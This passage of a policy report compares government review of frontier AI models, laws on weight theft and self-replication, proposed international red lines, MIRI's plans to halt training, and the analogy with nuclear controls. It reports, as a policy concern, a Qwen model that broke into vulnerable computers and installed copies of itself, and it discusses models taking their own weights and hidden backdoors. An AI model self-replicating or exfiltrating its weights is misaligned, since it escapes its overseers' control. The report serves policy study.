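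Cooperating with governments did not let Anthropic predict how they would treat its model. CEPA, a Washington research institute, notes that both the American and British governments had examined Fable 5 before its launch. The American government then forced it off the market within 24 hours of another company's complaint. A review can miss a problem, so a government needs some power to act afterwards. But developers will have less reason to volunteer for a review if a good result gives them little protection a few days later.

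### Open weights and the Chinese models

A review before release would matter most for open-weight models, because nobody can withdraw them afterwards. American policy has mostly not restricted them. In July 2024 the NTIA, a government agency, advised against restricting them at that time. It thought the evidence was too weak either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently, and recommended that the government collect and evaluate evidence and be ready to act if the risks grew.

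Monitoring has far smaller drawbacks than a ban, but if a government waits until a published model causes harm, it can only restrict later models. It can get an earlier warning by testing closed models, since open ones usually match them some months later.

The 2026 review process also excluded open-weight models. The administration finished designing the process in August but did not plan to publish it, according to Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free*. The article raised the possibility that officials wanted more American open models after the dispute over Chinese ones. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials told AI companies in the same week that they were considering including open-weight models after all.

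Including open-weight models in reviews by American intelligence agencies would affect American developers more than Chinese ones. Moonshot doesn't need American permission to publish Kimi K3 in China and is unlikely to volunteer for such a review. Export law would also be of little use, since it governs what leaves the United States and these weights come from abroad. The government could try to stop American cloud companies from hosting Chinese models, perhaps under its existing powers over technology from foreign adversaries. That would raise costs for law-abiding customers, while a criminal could still download the file or rent a server abroad. Such a ban would do more to reduce the danger of a hidden backdoor in a Chinese model, because many American businesses would stop using the model.

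### Theft and self-replication in European and state law

The European Union's AI Act requires more security than American federal law does. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must provide "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and the equipment it runs on. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the withdrawn American rule. The Act's preamble lists models "making copies of themselves" among the risks to consider.

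A code of practice from July 2025 gives developers a voluntary way to meet these duties. Signatories agree to keep a secure register of every device and location where they store unreleased weights, encrypt the files, and set up alerts for copying to devices they don't manage. They must also consider whether a model could replicate itself, and must report a serious security breach within five days, including one in which a model takes its own weights. The code thus requires developers to know where their copies are, much as RAND advises, but doesn't limit how many they have. The security commitment doesn't cover a model less capable than one whose weights people can already download.

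California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies more on public disclosure. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a safety framework. The framework must describe how they protect unreleased weights from "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". The law doesn't specify a level of protection, so a company can comply with a weak plan as long as it describes the plan honestly and follows it.

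SB 53 also requires developers to tell the state about critical incidents within 15 days. Theft of weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it results in death or injury. If a criminal group stole a frontier model and did nothing with it for six months, the developer would not have to report the theft under this rule until somebody got hurt. This is a serious gap, because a warning would help defenders most in the first weeks after a theft.

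New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, was originally broader. The bill that legislators passed in 2025 covered theft, "inadvertent release" and "escape of the model weights" if the event was evidence of a greater risk of critical harm. The governor signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's law, though New York kept a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours. Neither state limits how many copies a developer may make, and both treat self-replication only as a form of lost control.

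### International red lines

In March 2024 a group of Chinese and Western researchers, including Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, met in Beijing and proposed several red lines for AI. One is that no AI system should be able to "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval ...". This red line covers both exact copies and new systems of similar or greater ability.

The words "be able to" make this a strict rule. Palisade's smaller Qwen model broke into vulnerable computers and installed itself on them with no human help beyond the first instruction. Read literally, the rule already prohibits such a model, and this one's weights are public. A rule against building such systems could apply to future models, but governments would have to decide how well defended the test computers must be for a successful copy to count. A rule against letting such systems spread would be easier to define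 and would apply mainly to the people who run them.

In September 2025, during the annual meetings of the United Nations, more than 200 prominent people and over 70 organisations launched a *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. They asked governments to agree on red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026, and gave self-replication as one possible example. They left governments to decide the exact lines and how to check compliance, which made it easier for many people to sign but omitted the details states are most likely to disagree on.

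Neither text restricts the copies that people choose to make, so a company could run a million instances as long as its staff started them.

### Why some researchers would restrict training instead

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) have proposed a more detailed agreement. As Barnett describes it, states would ban training runs above a certain size and gather all large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres. They would also track new chips from the factory, restrict research that makes training more efficient, and let each other check all of this. People could keep using existing models, because Barnett doesn't consider them catastrophically dangerous.

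The plan builds on a draft treaty that Aaron Scher and colleagues at MIRI published in 2025. The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations, and requires monitoring for any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s. A rough calculation shows how the two limits fit together. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a training run might use 40% of that:

- Sixteen chips would perform 16 × 0.4 × 10¹⁵ = 6.4 × 10¹⁵ operations a second.
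- A run of 10²⁴ operations would take 10²⁴ ÷ (6.4 × 10¹⁵), or about 156 million seconds.
- That is about five years.

The owner of an unmonitored group of 16 chips would therefore have to run it for years to cross the training limit. But those chips have 1.28 TB of memory, enough to load a 1 TB model and start using it within minutes. Kimi K3, at about 1.56 TB, would need a few more chips. This difference is the main reason MIRI's researchers would restrict training rather than copying. Inspectors trying to stop people from running a dangerous model would have to find very small groups of chips, and they still couldn't verify that anyone had deleted the weights.

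The difference also affects how accurate inspectors must be. Suppose that the world has 10 million advanced chips and inspectors lose track of 0.05% of them, or 5,000. Barnett's lower figure for training a frontier model is 10,000 chips, so training one on the missing chips would take about twice as long. But the same chips could run 625 copies of a model the size of Kimi K3, at eight chips per copy. To prevent even one hidden copy, inspectors would have to account for all but seven of the 10 million chips. The 10 million total is invented, but the ratio between the chips needed to train a model and to run a copy comes from real models.

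MIRI's researchers do not ignore copies altogether. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, list weight security and limits on open release among the measures that most plans for a halt would need, because nobody could control a dangerous model once it had spread. They also rate how ready each measure is:

| Measure | Technical readiness |
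|---|---|
| Inspect data centres | High |
| Limit open releases | High |
| Protect weights from theft | Medium |
| Gather chips into registered data centres | Medium |
| Build chips that report their location | Low |
| Build models that run only on special hardware | Low |

A high rating means only that no technical obstacle remains. Governments could outlaw open releases now, but a halt would fail if one capable state refused to join.

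The same paper suggests stopping the production of new AI chips. Chip factories are so large and expensive that rival states could easily check whether one was running, and they would not have to find out what chips were doing inside a data centre, which is difficult. Barnett and colleagues think a halt could delay dangerous AI by decades if governments acted early enough. However, developers could still use existing chips for training, and the halt would also hurt every other industry that wanted new ones.

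### How far the nuclear comparison holds

Supporters of international limits often point to nuclear weapons, whose spread states have slowed by controlling the material. Natural uranium is fairly common. A bomb needs uranium that somebody has enriched in a large and specialised plant, and inspectors can measure what the plant produces. They check a site's accounts with a simple sum:

missing material = opening stock + deliveries − shipments − closing stock

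If a site starts the year with 500 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, receives 100, ships 80 and ends with 495, 25 kilograms are missing. If all 25 kilograms were uranium-235, the kind used in bombs, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency would have to assume that somebody might be able to build a weapon.

Inspectors can detect missing chips by comparing a company's stock with its records. If it starts with 100,000 chips, receives 20,000 and sells 5,000, it should have 115,000. If it can show inspectors only 114,000, then 1,000 are missing. This method can't detect the theft of weights, because the thief takes a copy, and a developer that had ten copies before the theft still has ten afterwards.

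| | Highly enriched uranium | Model weights | Advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the holder duplicate it? | No | Yes, in minutes | No |
| Does a theft leave a gap in the stock? | Yes | No | Yes |
| What does it take to make more? | An enrichment plant | A disk | One of a few advanced factories |
| Do ordinary businesses need it? | Hardly ever | Yes | Yes, in large numbers |

Chips are therefore the better equivalent of enriched uranium. Barnett notes that a few factories make nearly all of the most advanced chips, and that those factories depend on a few suppliers for essential machines and memory. Tracking new chips at the factory is much easier than finding those already sold, some of which smugglers have moved without leaving records. Barnett proposes that governments sell fewer chips to small buyers and offer them remote use of large data centres.

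The comparison between AI chips and nuclear material is weakest on everyday use. Most nuclear power stations run on uranium that can't be used in a bomb without further enrichment, so inspectors can treat the dangerous material separately. But the same AI chip can answer customers' questions and train a banned model, so inspectors who know where a chip is may not know what it is doing. The technology for checking this is still immature. If states didn't trust it, they could disconnect the chips and let rivals inspect them, but then nobody could use the chips to run existing models.

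The failure of an AI agreement could also spread a dangerous technology more widely than the failure of nuclear controls has. Nuclear controls have not stopped every state that wanted a bomb. North Korea left the non-proliferation treaty in 2003 and later tested several bombs, but its success did not give one to anyone else. If one state or company trained a dangerous model and the weights became public, anyone with suitable chips could use it. An AI agreement would therefore need to be stricter than the nuclear one to give the same protection.

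Nuclear arms control gives more reason to hope that rivals can accept inspections. Barnett cites the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union allowed intrusive monitoring of nuclear sites despite deep mistrust. He doubts that today's leaders would accept the same for AI, but thinks they might if they feared that the alternative was a race to catastrophe.

### Objections to government limits

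Critics of the June order doubted that export controls could contain an ability that several developers already had. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* cites AISI's simulated cyberattack, which GPT-5.5 completed in two of ten attempts and Mythos Preview in three. Moonshot released a new coding model in the week of the ban, and Z.ai published GLM-5.2 days later. Transformer accepts that a control can gain time. The order gained very little, since it left GPT-5.5 on sale and lasted less than three weeks.

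An agreement that covered every leading developer would avoid this problem but would be much harder to reach. States could hide chips in military data centres, and developers could spread one training run over many small groups of chips. Barnett admits that nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many. He concludes that governments should start tracking early, but someone less worried about AI could object that governments would be paying for a system that may never work.

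The objection about state power is strongest when officials decide case by case. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, complained that appointees were choosing who could use new models with "No law. No process. No oversight." The Pentagon had already blacklisted Anthropic after the company refused to let it use Claude for surveillance or autonomous warfare, so outsiders had reason to wonder whether the order was about security or revenge. Rozenshtein thinks that if the government is going to switch models on and off, Congress should set standards and a defined procedure. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic also wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, under a law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

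Clearer law would reduce arbitrary decisions but not the amount of power involved. MIRI's proposals might require governments to track leading researchers, interview them about their work and ban some lines of research. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that this would greatly expand international authority over AI, but they argue that controlling dangerous models once they exist would be more intrusive still. That is a good argument for acting early if such models are coming, but otherwise people would give up freedom for little gain in safety.

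The lost benefits also depend on what a government restricts. The June order took a working product away from businesses and security teams, and Stamos thought it would help China in the race to develop AI. MIRI's plan would let people keep using existing models, so they would miss out only on future improvements. That loss could still be enormous if better models would have cured diseases or raised incomes, and it would grow every year the halt lasted. Barnett expects restraint to become politically harder as businesses come to depend on AI and investors fund data centres on the assumption that models will keep improving.
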